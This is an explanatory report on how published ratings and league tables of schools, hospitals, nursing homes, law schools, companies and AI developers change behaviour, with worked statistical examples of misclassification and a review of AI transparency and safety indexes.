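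Progress 8 removed the special reward for borderline pupils from the main measure, but England still publishes the share who reach a set grade in English and maths. Many schools also found a new way to raise their scores by entering pupils for a short computer-skills qualification, which could fill one of the eight slots until the government stopped counting it. A single pupil with almost no grades could greatly lower a small school's average, which gave schools a reason to want that pupil to leave before the exams. In 2018 the government limited how much one very low result could count.

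It is hard to tell whether weak pupils got more attention, because the new measure applied to every state school in England at once, and harder exams with a different grading scale arrived at about the same time. Progress 8 also uses primary school test results as its starting point. Those tests were cancelled during the pandemic for pupils who took their GCSEs in 2025 and 2026, so schools have no Progress 8 scores for those years.

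### Designs that might limit the damage

Publishing more measures leaves fewer aspects of quality unpublished. Lu's results suggest choosing measures of work that shares staff and routines with the unpublished work, since clinical care close to the published measures did not deteriorate. But a longer list is not always better, because physician groups in Wisconsin had to choose which measures to work on.

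One broad outcome can sometimes replace many narrow measures. Werner, Konetzka and colleagues (2009), in *Impact of Public Reporting on Quality of Postacute Care*, studied people who went to a nursing home to recover after a hospital stay. Most of the published measures improved once publication began, but the rate of avoidable returns to hospital did not. A broad outcome can reveal a problem that narrow measures miss. This doesn't show that publishing the outcome would solve the problem. Returns to hospital also depend on how ill people were and on luck, and in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a less precise measure should carry a weaker reward.

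A regulator could also rotate its measures, or keep them secret until the period they cover is over. In the version of the model where only total effort matters, suppose each kind of care has an even chance of being the one published. Each then brings half the expected reward. Total effort rises from 12 to 13.5 instead of 15, but staff no longer have a reason to abandon either task. The regulator must still be able to measure both, and people will find it harder to follow a home's progress if the published measure changes every year.

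The idea that unpublished quality gets worse is a prediction rather than a finding, but there is evidence of what organisations do when they know when they will be assessed. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* (2025) found that American nursing homes improved several important aspects of care for an inspection, and that nearly all of these improvements disappeared as soon as it was over. The inspection ratings still predicted which homes were relatively better, so they were of some use to families. Unpredictable visits, or records that cover the whole year, would give homes less reason to save their effort for inspection day.

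Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A nursing home could put one employee in charge of preventing sores and another in charge of activities. Separating tasks is less reliable under publication than under individual pay, because the published score belongs to the whole home and its managers can still move money from activities to preventing sores. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that employers often use rules instead of rewards when they cannot measure performance well. For a nursing home, that could mean a legal minimum for activities staff, which inspectors can check even if nobody can measure good company.

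## How often do published ratings put an organisation in the wrong class?

An organisation is misclassified when its rating puts it in a class that its true performance does not merit. This can happen because inspectors round scores up or nursing homes leave falls out of their reports, but it also happens when everyone reports honestly. Deaths and exam results depend partly on luck, and luck matters most where an organisation has few cases.

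### A worked example

Suppose each hospital in a country does 200 operations of one kind a year, on equally ill patients. At an average hospital, 2 percent of these patients die, an average of four a year. A bad hospital has twice that death rate, an average of eight deaths a year. The regulator flags any hospital with nine or more deaths in a year.

The Poisson distribution gives the chance of each number of deaths when many patients each face a small, independent risk. If a hospital expects m deaths, the chance of exactly k is:

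P(k) = e⁻ᵐ × mᵏ ÷ k!

Here e is about 2.718, and k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. For an average hospital (m = 4), the chance of nine deaths is 1.3 percent, of ten 0.5 percent, of eleven 0.2 percent, and of twelve or more about 0.1 percent. These add up to about 2 percent, which is how often the regulator flags an average hospital. The same sum for a bad hospital (m = 8) is 41 percent.

Those odds seem less tolerable when converted into numbers of hospitals. The table assumes 1,000 hospitals, of which 50 are bad. In the last column, the regulator pools three years of data and flags hospitals with 20 or more deaths. The expected number of deaths is 12 at an average hospital and 24 at a bad one.

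| | One year of data | Three years pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Average hospitals flagged, out of 950 | 20 | 20 |
| Bad hospitals flagged, out of 50 | 20 (41%) | 41 (82%) |
| Bad hospitals missed | 30 | 9 |
| Share of flags that are false | 50% | 33% |

With one year of data, half of the flagged hospitals are average ones that had bad luck. Because of regression to the mean, about four in five flagged hospitals would not be flagged the following year, even if none of them changed anything.

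Real hospitals differ by degrees rather than falling into two groups. That makes the regulator's job harder, because most poor performers are less than twice as bad as average.

### Reliability and shrinkage

Reliability is the share of the variation in published scores that reflects real differences between organisations:

reliability = variance between hospitals ÷ (variance between hospitals + sampling variance ÷ n)

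Variance measures how widely values spread around their average. The sampling variance is the spread among individual patients' outcomes at the same hospital, and n is the number of patients.

In the example, the variance between hospitals is 0.000019 and the sampling variance for a single operation is about 0.0205. With 200 operations, the reliability is 0.16, so luck accounts for 84 percent of the variation in death rates. Three years of data, or 600 operations, raise the reliability to 0.36, and reaching 0.5 takes more than 1,000 operations.

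Statisticians use reliability to correct extreme scores, by moving each one towards the average:

corrected rate = overall average + reliability × (observed rate − overall average)

Shrinkage corrects a hospital's observed death rate by moving it towards the average for all hospitals. A hospital with nine deaths in 200 operations has an observed rate of 4.5 percent. The average across all 1,000 hospitals is 2.1 percent, so the corrected rate is about 2.5 percent. If the hospital had the same observed rate over 600 operations, the corrected rate would be about 3 percent, because more of the excess over the average would probably be real.

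*The limitations of using school league tables to inform school choice* (Leckie and Goldstein, 2009) explains that England has used the same method in its official school tables. In the paper's data, the formula gives a reliability of about 0.96 for a school with 190 pupils in the exam year. Exam scores are much more reliable than death rates because they place every pupil on a fine scale, while death rates are based only on whether each patient died.

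Shrinkage makes estimates more accurate on average, but it can make a small, dangerous hospital look ordinary. In *Composite Measures For Predicting Surgical Mortality In The Hospital*, Dimick, Staiger and colleagues (2009) combined each hospital's death rate with the number of operations it did. For all six operations they studied, the combination predicted later performance better than either figure alone.

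### Funnel plots

A funnel plot shows how much of the difference between hospitals could be luck, without ranking them. Each hospital is a dot, with its number of operations on the horizontal axis and its death rate on the vertical axis. Two curves mark the range that would contain about 95 percent of average hospitals. The curves get closer together as the number of operations rises, which gives the plot its funnel shape. In the example, the range would be roughly 0 to 4 percent for a hospital with 200 operations and 1 to 3 percent for one with 800. A death rate of 3.5 percent would therefore be unremarkable at the first hospital but a cause for concern at the second.

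Someone still has to decide how far apart to draw the curves. With the 99.99 percent limits that Britain's heart surgeons first used, a hospital in the example would stand out only if it had at least 15 deaths, and a bad hospital would have that many less than 2 percent of the time.

A funnel plot is also less useful to someone choosing between two hospitals. In *League tables and their limitations*, Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996) point out that two organisations can clearly differ from each other even when neither is statistically distinguishable from the average.

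### Few surgeons or hospitals do enough operations

Goldstein and Spiegelhalter reanalysed New York's bypass results for 17 of the 87 surgeons named in the figures for 1990 to 1992. The state's method marked two of the 17 as worse than average and one as better. After shrinkage, only one of the three still differed clearly from average. When they estimated the uncertainty in each surgeon's rank, they could confidently place only five of the 17 in the top or bottom half of the table, and only two after shrinkage.

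Green and Wintfeld complained that 46 percent of New York's surgeons moved from one half of the table to the other in a single year, and blamed the state's risk adjustment. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter replied that such movement is inevitable when people of broadly similar ability are ranked. The surgeon ranked 87th in the 1993 table told the *New York Times* that he wanted to tell "the next poor guy at the bottom of the list not to panic", which suggests that he had reached the same view.

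Dimick, Welch and Birkmeyer (2004), in *Surgical Mortality as an Indicator of Hospital Quality*, calculated how many times a hospital must perform each of seven operations before a doubling of its death rate can be detected. Most hospitals performed enough bypass operations, for which the minimum was 219, but for each of the other six operations most hospitals performed too few.

| Operation | Hospitals that did enough to detect a doubled death rate |
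|---|---|
| Coronary bypass | 90% |
| Opening the skull (craniotomy) | 33% |
| Heart surgery on children | 25% |
| Repair of a bulge in the main abdominal artery | 8% |
| Removal of part of the pancreas | 2% |
| Removal of part of the gullet | 1% |
| Hip replacement | under 1% |

Hip replacement is at the bottom because so few patients die of it. A hospital would need to do 2,668 of these operations before its death rate could be used to judge how well it does them. Death rates are less informative about quality when the operation is safer.

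A record of no deaths can also mislead. The medical news site MDedge reports on a study of hospitals with no recorded deaths from one of five operations. These hospitals had done fewer of the operations than others, and their later death rates were mostly about the same. For pancreatic cancer surgery, their later death rate was higher, at 11.2 percent compared with 8.7 percent at other hospitals.

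In June 2013 England's health service began publishing results for named surgeons in about ten specialties. Walker and colleagues (2013), in *Public reporting of surgeon outcomes*, asked whether these surgeons did enough operations for the figures to identify poor performers. A typical bowel cancer surgeon would have needed to do ten times as many operations a year for poor performance to have even a 60 percent chance of being detected, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Public reporting of death rates doesn't catch poor performance*. The researchers worried about "false complacency", in which patients and managers assume that surgeons who haven't been flagged as poor performers are good ones.

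In *Public reporting of death rates is unlikely to identify poorly performing surgeons*, an announcement by the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, one of the team recommends measuring outcomes that are more common than death and, where numbers are low, reporting on the surgical team or hospital instead of the surgeon. Dimick, Staiger and Birkmeyer (2006), in *Are mortality rates for different operations related*, consider combining deaths from several operations to get larger numbers. But a combined figure can hide the fact that a hospital is good at most operations and dangerous at one.

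### Can parents use school tables to predict anything?

Even reliable results can be a poor guide if the organisation changes before anyone uses them. Parents who chose an English secondary school in autumn 2008 could see the GCSE results of pupils who sat their exams in 2007, seven years before their own children would sit theirs in 2014.

Leckie and Goldstein studied 266 schools, adjusting results for pupils' earlier test scores and backgrounds. Schools' performance in 2007 had a correlation of 0.89 with their performance a year earlier, but only 0.64 with their performance five years earlier. They used the five-year correlation to predict results seven years ahead, in 2014, which probably understates the uncertainty.

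For a school whose 190 exam-year pupils now do about 0.4 of a grade better per exam than similar pupils elsewhere, Leckie and Goldstein's formula predicts an advantage of about a quarter of a grade by 2014. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.4 of a grade worse than average to 0.9 better. Having more pupils would hardly narrow that range, because most of the uncertainty is about how the school will change.

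In 2007, 62.7 percent of all pairs of schools differed by more than chance could easily explain, but Leckie and Goldstein could predict such a difference in 2014 for only 2.1 percent of pairs. They concluded that school tables are of very little use to parents.

Allen and Burgess (2013), in *Evaluating the provision of school performance information for school choice*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion using data on 500,000 pupils. A child who went to the local school with the best published results would be twice as likely to do better than the average for local schools as to do worse.

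In *A response to Allen and Burgess*, Goldstein criticised an earlier version of their paper. He wrote that the paper had no significance tests and that its finding was to be expected, because schools with high raw results usually still have them six years later. He also noted that the advantage was much weaker or absent when parents used value-added scores, which take pupils' earlier attainment into account.

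The two sides disagree more about how much certainty a parent needs than about the data. If school performance follows a bell curve, as Leckie and Goldstein's model assumes, their correlation implies that when two schools are picked at random, the one with better published results will turn out better about 70 percent of the time. That is useful to a parent, who has to choose a school anyway and loses nothing by choosing the one more likely to be better, but it would be a poor basis for sacking a headteacher.

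### Old data or noisy data

Pooling several years of data reduces the effect of luck but may include out-of-date performance. Healio (2013) reports that the researchers in the study of English surgeons suggested pooling three or five years of data, but warned that a surgeon's skill and practice may change in that time. The earlier hospital example illustrates this problem.

| Hospital's true death rate in years 1, 2 and 3 | Chance of a flag on year 3 alone | Chance of a flag on all three years |
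|---|---|---|
| 2%, 2%, 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 4%, 4%, 4% | 41% | 82% |
| 2%, 2%, 4% (has just got worse) | 41% | 19% |
| 4%, 4%, 2% (has just improved) | 2% | 53% |

Pooled data are much better for identifying a hospital that has been bad for years, but new problems take longer to show up in them. A hospital that has just fixed an old problem is still more likely than not to be flagged, which weakens the reward for improving.

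The benefit of pooling several years of results depends on where the uncertainty comes from. Pooling helps a lot with rare deaths, because the uncertainty comes mostly from luck. It helps much less with school exams, because most of the uncertainty comes from changes in schools' performance. Leckie and Goldstein (2011), in *A note on ‘The limitations of school league tables to inform school choice’*, found that using eight years of tables instead of only the latest barely improved their predictions.

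### Stars, cut-offs and rival ratings

A star rating turns a smooth scale into a few steps, which makes small differences look large. Suppose the regulator gives the hospitals in the example stars according to the number of deaths in a year. An exactly average hospital, which deserves three stars, could get any rating:

| Deaths in 200 operations | Stars | Chance for an average hospital |
|---|---|---|
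| 0 or 1 | 5 | 9% |
| 2 | 4 | 15% |
| 3 or 4 | 3 | 39% |
| 5 or 6 | 2 | 26% |
| 7 or more | 1 | 11% |

The hospital gets the right rating less than half the time, and its stars change from one year to the next almost three times in four. A single death separates a three-star hospital from a two-star one, although that difference is almost meaningless. Readers could easily see this from a published rate with its confidence interval, but they can't see it from the stars.

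Rating bodies also disagree. In *National Hospital Ratings Systems Share Few Common Scores*, Austin and colleagues (2015) compared four national ratings of American hospitals. No hospital was a high performer in all four, and only 10 percent of the 844 hospitals that at least one system rated highly were also rated highly by another. The systems measured different things, such as safety or reputation, so their disagreement does not mean that most of the ratings were wrong. But a patient who sees only one rating cannot tell how much it depends on which body issued it.

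Ratings based on the same exam results can also differ. When Leckie and Goldstein also adjusted for the average ability of each school's intake, the new scores correlated 0.83 with the old ones, and grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, fell considerably. Neither set of scores is wrong, since the old ones suit parents, who want to know how well their child will do whatever the reason, and the new ones are fairer to schools that can't control their intake.

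### Can a noisy table still make organisations improve?

A defender of league tables could argue that a table can be useful even if it is inaccurate, because managers only need to believe that better work will improve their chances of a good rating. There is some support for this argument, since the Wisconsin hospitals with the lowest scores trusted the data least and still did the most to improve.

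Noise in the ratings weakens the incentive to improve. Suppose a hospital's board would pay $1 million a year to avoid a flag. If flags were always right, halving the death rate would be worth the full $1 million to a bad hospital. In the example, halving the rate lowers the chance of a flag from 41 to 2 percent, so it is worth about $390,000. At a bad hospital with only 50 operations a year, where the regulator flags four or more deaths, it is worth about $120,000. An average hospital that halved its death rate would gain only about $20,000, because it was unlikely to be flagged anyway.

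Managers may not make this calculation, and an embarrassed manager may react to a flag as if luck played no part in it. That reaction helps patients if the hospital is bad. But half the flags in the example go to average hospitals, which might spend money on a problem they don't have, lose patients or start refusing risky cases. The other 30 of the 50 bad hospitals get no flag and face no pressure.

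If the regulator waited for two flagged years in a row before naming a hospital, almost every hospital it named would be bad, but it would find only about eight of the 50 bad ones. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter suggest using rankings to choose which organisations to study more closely, not to judge them. In the example, the regulator would visit about 40 hospitals and read their case notes before publishing anything. It would find nothing wrong at half of them, but that seems better than shaming 20 hospitals for bad luck.

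## Do ratings that no law requires change the organisations they rate?

An unmandated rating is a score or ranking that an outside body publishes without any legal requirement. Many magazines and campaign groups publish such ratings, although they lack a regulator's power to make, for example, a hospital hand over its case notes. Law schools and large companies have been rated this way for decades, and AI developers since 2023. According to a well-known argument in economics, nobody even needs to force organisations to disclose anything, because the public will treat silence as bad news.

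### Why silence ought to look bad

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out a version of this argument in 1981. Suppose five factories have safety scores from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and buyers pay more to factories they think are safer. Each factory knows its own score and can prove it for free, but can't lie about it.

1. If no factory publishes, buyers assume that each has the average score, 3. The factory with a 5 does better by publishing.
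2. The silent factories now average 2.5, so the factory with a 4 publishes.
3. The average of the rest falls to 2, so the factory with a 3 publishes. It then falls to 1.5, and the factory with a 2 publishes.
4. Only the worst factory is still silent, and buyers can work out that its score is 1.

If buyers assume that a factory that hides its safety score has the average score of all the silent factories, any factory above that average gains by publishing. Each one that publishes lowers the average for the rest, until only the worst has no reason to publish. Economists call this unravelling. It stops early if publishing is costly. If factories score 1, 2, 3 and so on, and publishing costs the equivalent of 1.2 points, the factory with a 3 would end up with 1.8 by publishing and 2 by staying silent, so the worst three stay silent. Silence is also weaker evidence of a low score if buyers suspect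 that a factory never measured its safety, and under this argument an unsafe factory has no reason to start measuring.

Buyers must also draw the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory test of this. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. A second player then guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was high, and the second earned more when it was accurate. Revealing the number cost nothing, so in theory players should hide only the lowest number. In fact they tended to reveal high numbers and hide low ones, and many of the guessers were not suspicious enough of silence. Guessers became more sceptical when they repeatedly learned what the hidden numbers had been, but someone choosing a school or a hospital rarely gets such feedback.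 The five Cardiff schools that left out their latest exam results, and had done badly in them, may have been relying on this lack of suspicion.

An outside rater can make up for readers' lack of suspicion by giving a silent organisation a low score.

### Companies with poor environmental ratings

*How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) studied environmental ratings that a private agency, KLD, sold to investors who wanted to avoid irresponsible companies. KLD had greatly expanded the number of companies it rated, so many received their first rating for reasons unrelated to anything they had done. The paper used the Toxics Release Inventory to compare emissions from companies whose first rating was poor with emissions from companies that got better ratings or none.

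The poorly rated companies later improved more than the others. The response was strongest in heavily regulated industries and among companies that had cheap ways to improve.

The study of KLD's ratings is some of the best evidence that a rating that no law requires can change what companies do, because it has a comparison group and measures something other than the rating itself. But the emissions inventory allows factories to estimate their own releases. KLD also counted high toxic emissions against a company, so some of the worst-rated companies may just have had an unusually bad year and improved afterwards regardless of the rating.

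### Law schools and *U.S. News*

The magazine *U.S. News & World Report* has ranked American law schools every year since 1990. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed deans, staff and students about the effects, and published their first major account in *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007). Schools had moved scholarship money from students in need to applicants with high test scores, which counted towards the ranking. Some put applicants with low scores into part-time courses, because part-time students' scores did not count at the time. Others gave unemployed graduates short-term jobs so that they would count as employed.

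The rankings clearly changed these schools, but it's hard to see how most of the changes made anyone a better lawyer. Some schools also falsified their data. In 2011 Villanova and the University of Illinois admitted that their law schools had reported inflated figures for new students, and the American Bar Association later fined Illinois $250,000.

In November 2022 Yale's law school, long ranked first by *U.S. News*, stopped supplying data to the magazine. Its dean complained that the ranking penalised schools for helping students into public-interest work and for giving aid according to need. Harvard withdrew on the same day and dozens of others followed. The magazine ranked them anyway, using figures that schools must publish to keep their accreditation. It also changed its formula to rely less on reputation surveys and more on bar exam results and employment, and Yale came joint first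 in the next ranking.

The magazine could survive the boycott only because someone else required the schools to publish data. KLD's ratings also drew partly on emissions data that companies had to report by law, so neither case shows that ratings can replace disclosure rules. Raters of AI developers have had much less compulsory data.

### An index of how much AI developers reveal

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies that build foundation models, the large AI models that other products run on. A company can earn one point for each of 100 pieces of information it discloses, such as the energy used in training or its whistleblower policy. The index measures disclosure, not safety, so a company can earn a point by clearly describing a weak policy.

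*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the index's third edition and how scores have changed. The table shows eight of the nine companies that the index scored in both 2024 and 2025.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
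| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Number of companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |

The averages in the bottom rows aren't like for like, so the sharp rise and later collapse in transparency that they seem to show may be misleading. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) nevertheless repeats that transparency declined in 2025.

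In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves. In 2024 they asked companies to write their own reports, which could include information the companies had never published. Companies disclosed new information for an average of 16.6 of the 100 items, which is most of the 21-point rise. The index almost certainly caused much of this disclosure, because the information appeared in reports that companies wrote for it. Some of it was easy to disclose, such as when several companies clarified that they had not used human labour to create training data.

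In 2025 the researchers kept only nine of the 100 items unchanged and made several of the others stricter. They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time, and these four companies averaged about 22 points. The average score of the nine companies rated in both years fell by only 5 or 6 points, compared with 17 for the headline figure, and the stricter items explain part of that smaller fall.

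Some companies became more secretive. OpenAI named its supplier of computing power in 2024 but not in 2025. AI21 Labs, which still scored 66, stopped disclosing how much data it trained on. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74 to 30 percent.

The researchers wrote reports for six companies that had refused, and these scored about half as much as the reports that companies wrote themselves. Ten others, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple, took no part and received no score, so a reader who looks only at the published table will not think less of them for not taking part.

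### Why the largest developers settle in the middle

Five of the companies, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety at the leading developers. In 2025 they all scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. The three highest scorers mainly sell to other businesses, which have more use for details about a model's risks and training data than consumers do.

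The idea that companies try to stay off the bottom of the table fits the scores, but nobody has tested it. Meta's score roughly halved in one year, which would be strange if the company were trying to do that. Companies also have reasons to hide particular facts. Several face copyright lawsuits over their training data, for example, and information about that data could help the plaintiffs.

Google objects that exact figures on computing power could help competitors, or people with bad intentions, work out its methods. Anthropic said that the information for 27 items was proprietary. These concerns are reasonable for some technical details, but less so for other information. For instance, several of Google's rivals said what they would do with a user's data after a deletion request, but Google did not. Of the companies that declined to take part, one said that it wasn't an AI developer and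 another that its team was too busy.

### Grades for safety practices

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to judge how responsibly companies behave as well as how much they reveal. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, says in its summary that it hopes to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

Its staff gather public evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and plans to prevent an existential catastrophe, and send each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then grade the companies from A+ to F in the areas they know best, deciding for themselves how much each indicator matters. The overall score is the average across the six areas.

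The table compares the July 2026 grades with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). The July edition was still the latest listed on the institute's website in early December 2026.

| | December 2025 | July 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | Yes |
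| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | Yes |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.98) | D− (0.87) | No |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | No |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | No |
| Mistral | not graded | F (0.33) | No |

Seven of the eight companies graded both times got a lower score in July, but three of those falls were tiny. A fall of 0.03 in OpenAI's score was enough to lower its grade, though the report's text still lists it as a C+. The institute had also added two indicators, on harmful incidents and military use, and a new member had joined the panel.

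The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. This may be because open companies are also more careful, but answering itself earns credit, since one indicator is whether a company engaged with the survey. xAI, which had taken part in every earlier edition, did not respond this time and fell from fourth place to seventh.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume their official reports are true. CMS made much the same assumption about nursing homes' staffing figures in 2009, before it switched to payroll records.

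### Are the raters independent?

Both indexes get much of their information from the companies they rate, but outsiders decide the scores, and the institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest. The institute has strong views on AI policy, however. One indicator is whether a company endorsed the institute's own October 2025 statement on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Another is how the company engages with AI safety laws, which the institute campaigns for. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, accuses AI companies of "sprinting toward a cliff".

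A company can therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about regulation. The effect is probably small. If reviewers weighted the ten indicators in that area equally, these two would make up about 3 percent of the overall score.

A deeper objection is that the index gives existential safety as much weight as the harm AI already does. Mistral's leaders have played down the most extreme risks, so they might well reject that weighting. But Mistral would still do badly if existential safety were left out, because it failed four of the other five areas, including current harms.

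The transparency index has a different potential conflict of interest, because one of its lead researchers, Kevin Klyman, took a job at Google in October 2025. The team disclosed this in the paper, and wrote that the scores were final by then and that a colleague reviewed his work. Two team members had also scored every item separately, and they agreed 89 percent of the time.

The two indexes agree fairly well about the eight companies they both rate, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. This agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than usual, because both indexes give credit for published documents and so could share the same mistake. For example, a developer with excellent security but poor paperwork would score badly in both.

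### Rating the models themselves

Some newer ratings test AI models directly, which makes it harder to score well through paperwork. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) introduced one, the Safety Index, which measures how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones about the same subjects. Without the second measure, a model that refused everything would get the top score. The index combines four public tests with a fifth that Artificial Analysis built to check whether refusals hold up when users try common tricks to get around them.

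This first version covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, in areas such as child safety, self-harm and weapons. It leaves out bias and manipulation, where people disagree about the right answer. It also barely covers how a developer protects its models from theft or decides whether to release them. Developers could train their models on the public tests, which would raise their scores without necessarily making the models refuse other dangerous requests.

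Artificial Analysis drew up its list of risks with Nvidia and Microsoft, and industry partners helped identify which harms mattered most. Companies that build AI models have therefore influenced what this index measures. Critics of the Future of Life Institute can instead complain that campaigners influenced its index.

Ties to a rated company don't always produce flattering results. Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, developed new tests with Nvidia but says it pays for its public evaluations itself. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the first results from Gray Swan's public tracker ranked an Nvidia model as the most vulnerable to hidden malicious instructions, which worked against it 94.3 percent of the time. Gray Swan's co-founder, Zico Kolter, hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top", but it is too new to show whether developers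 respond.

### Has a rating made any AI developer safer?

The clearest change a rating has caused is more disclosure. An earlier study found that, by the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 companies that had promised the US government to protect their models from theft had published nothing about how they did so. In the 2025 transparency index, 8 of 13 companies described their security measures, and Wan and colleagues say some did so because of the index. Disclosure makes it easier for outsiders to criticise a company's security, but it does not show that any company improved it.

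There is less evidence that the safety index has changed the companies it rates. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that in December 2025 the index's reviewers urged OpenAI to do more to prevent psychosis and suicide among users and to be less adversarial towards alleged victims. OpenAI's grade for current harms then rose from C− to C, but the institute had changed the indicators for that area, and its July report describes a growing number of wrongful-death claims against AI companies. The better grade is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI followed the advice.

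The law explains the changes to two companies' safety frameworks at least as well as their grades do. A safety framework is the document in which a developer sets out how it will manage severe risks. Meta, the only company whose overall score rose, had published a more detailed one, and Google DeepMind had updated its framework to cover the risk that AI could manipulate people. The Future of Life Institute notes that companies made such updates as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. Wan and colleagues point out that the manipulation risk matches one named in the European Union's code of practice for AI developers.

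Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped their most demanding commitment, which was to pause development unilaterally if their systems came close to certain danger thresholds. Some made a pause depend on what competitors did. They made these changes even though the institute has been publishing grades since 2024. The reviewers said that such changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B−, perhaps because the rest of its framework had become more detailed. If a company can drop such a promise and still get a better grade, the grade gives it little reason to keep the promise.

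The companies might have weakened their promises further without the index. The grades cannot show whether they would have, because the index covers nearly all of the leading developers and leaves few similar companies to compare them with. Chatterji and Toffel avoided this problem by studying companies that a rating agency had only just begun to cover. Researchers could try something similar with Mistral, which joined the safety index in July 2026. They could run the same safety tests on models it released before and after its first grade, and compare the change with that at developers whose rating status stayed the same. One company is too few for a firm conclusion, but the test would at least measure the behaviour of Mistral's models rather than its paperwork.

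## Under what conditions does publication lead to improvement?

Publicity seems to have raised exam results in England and made some American workplaces safer, but it is unclear whether star ratings improved nursing homes. Several researchers have listed conditions that might explain these differences. The most ambitious attempt is by the directors of the Transparency Policy Project.

### The action cycle

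Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, studied 18 policies, 15 of them American, that make organisations publish specified facts in order to change specified behaviour. They call this targeted transparency. Such a policy works through what they call an action cycle, which for a restaurant's hygiene grade has roughly four steps:

1. Diners see the card in the window and understand it.
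2. Some of them eat somewhere else because of it.
3. The owner notices that takings have fallen and works out why.
4. The owner cleans the kitchen.

Publication can fail to bring improvement at any step between the release of information and the organisation's response. Home buyers rarely see figures on toxic releases while choosing a house. Workers who learn that a chemical is dangerous may have no other job to go to. A food company might blame falling sales on a rival's advertising when shoppers are reacting to its nutrition labels. An organisation that understands the problem may still prefer to hide it.

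According to *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies* (Weil, Fung and colleagues, 2006), the most important condition for success is that information becomes "embedded" in the decisions of both the people who use it and the organisation. Fung and colleagues call information embedded when it becomes part of how people routinely make decisions. To become embedded, it must be worth having, available when and where people make their choice, and easy to understand. The organisation must also be able to take people's reactions into account in its own decisions.

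The book also distinguishes between having an effect and being effective. Suppose shoppers read a nutrition label and switch to biscuits with less sugar but more saturated fat. The label has had an effect, but it has not achieved the government's aim of reducing heart disease.

### How eight policies fared

Fung and colleagues compared eight American policies in detail. They rated how much users and organisations took the information into account in their decisions, and used existing studies to judge whether each policy worked. They called a policy "highly effective" if it had changed the behaviour of most users and organisations in the intended direction, and "moderately effective" if it had done so for a substantial share, but with gaps and side effects.

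| What organisations had to publish | Embedded in users' decisions | Embedded in organisations' decisions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company accounts | High | High | Highly effective |
| Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles | High | High | Highly effective |
| Mortgage lending by race and income | Moderate to high | High during mergers, otherwise low | Highly effective |
| Nutrition labels | High for some shoppers, low for others | Moderate | Moderately effective |
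| Toxic releases | Low | Low to moderate | Moderately effective |
| Chemical hazards at work | Low for workers, moderate for firms choosing suppliers | Low for decisions about workers, moderate for those about suppliers | Moderately effective |
| Heart surgery results in New York and Pennsylvania | Low | Low to moderate | Ineffective |
| Plans to close a plant or lay off many workers | Low | Low | Ineffective |

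The mortgage disclosure policy worked even though few borrowers looked up the figures. Community groups used them to show that banks were discriminating by race. A bank could often ignore such complaints, but not when it wanted to merge with another bank, because federal regulators then checked how well it served poorer areas. Closure notices failed because employers had to give only 60 days' warning, and by then they had already decided to close.

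Two of the verdicts are less certain than they appear. The book's text says that New York's heart surgery reports may have been moderately effective and that only Pennsylvania's may have been ineffective. The verdict on restaurant grades relied partly on the disputed fall in food poisoning. Without that evidence, the grade cards still affected diners and owners, but the book distinguishes between having an effect and being effective, so this does not make them effective.

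### Pressure through reputation

The action cycle normally starts with users, yet low-scoring hospitals in Wisconsin improved even though they did not expect to lose patients. Judith Hibbard, who led that research, set out requirements that fit this case better. She argued that to threaten a hospital's reputation, publicity should include a ranking that is published, widely seen and easy for the public to understand. Later reports should show whether the hospital has improved. England's star ratings met these requirements, but Scotland's hospital death rates, which were little used, did not.

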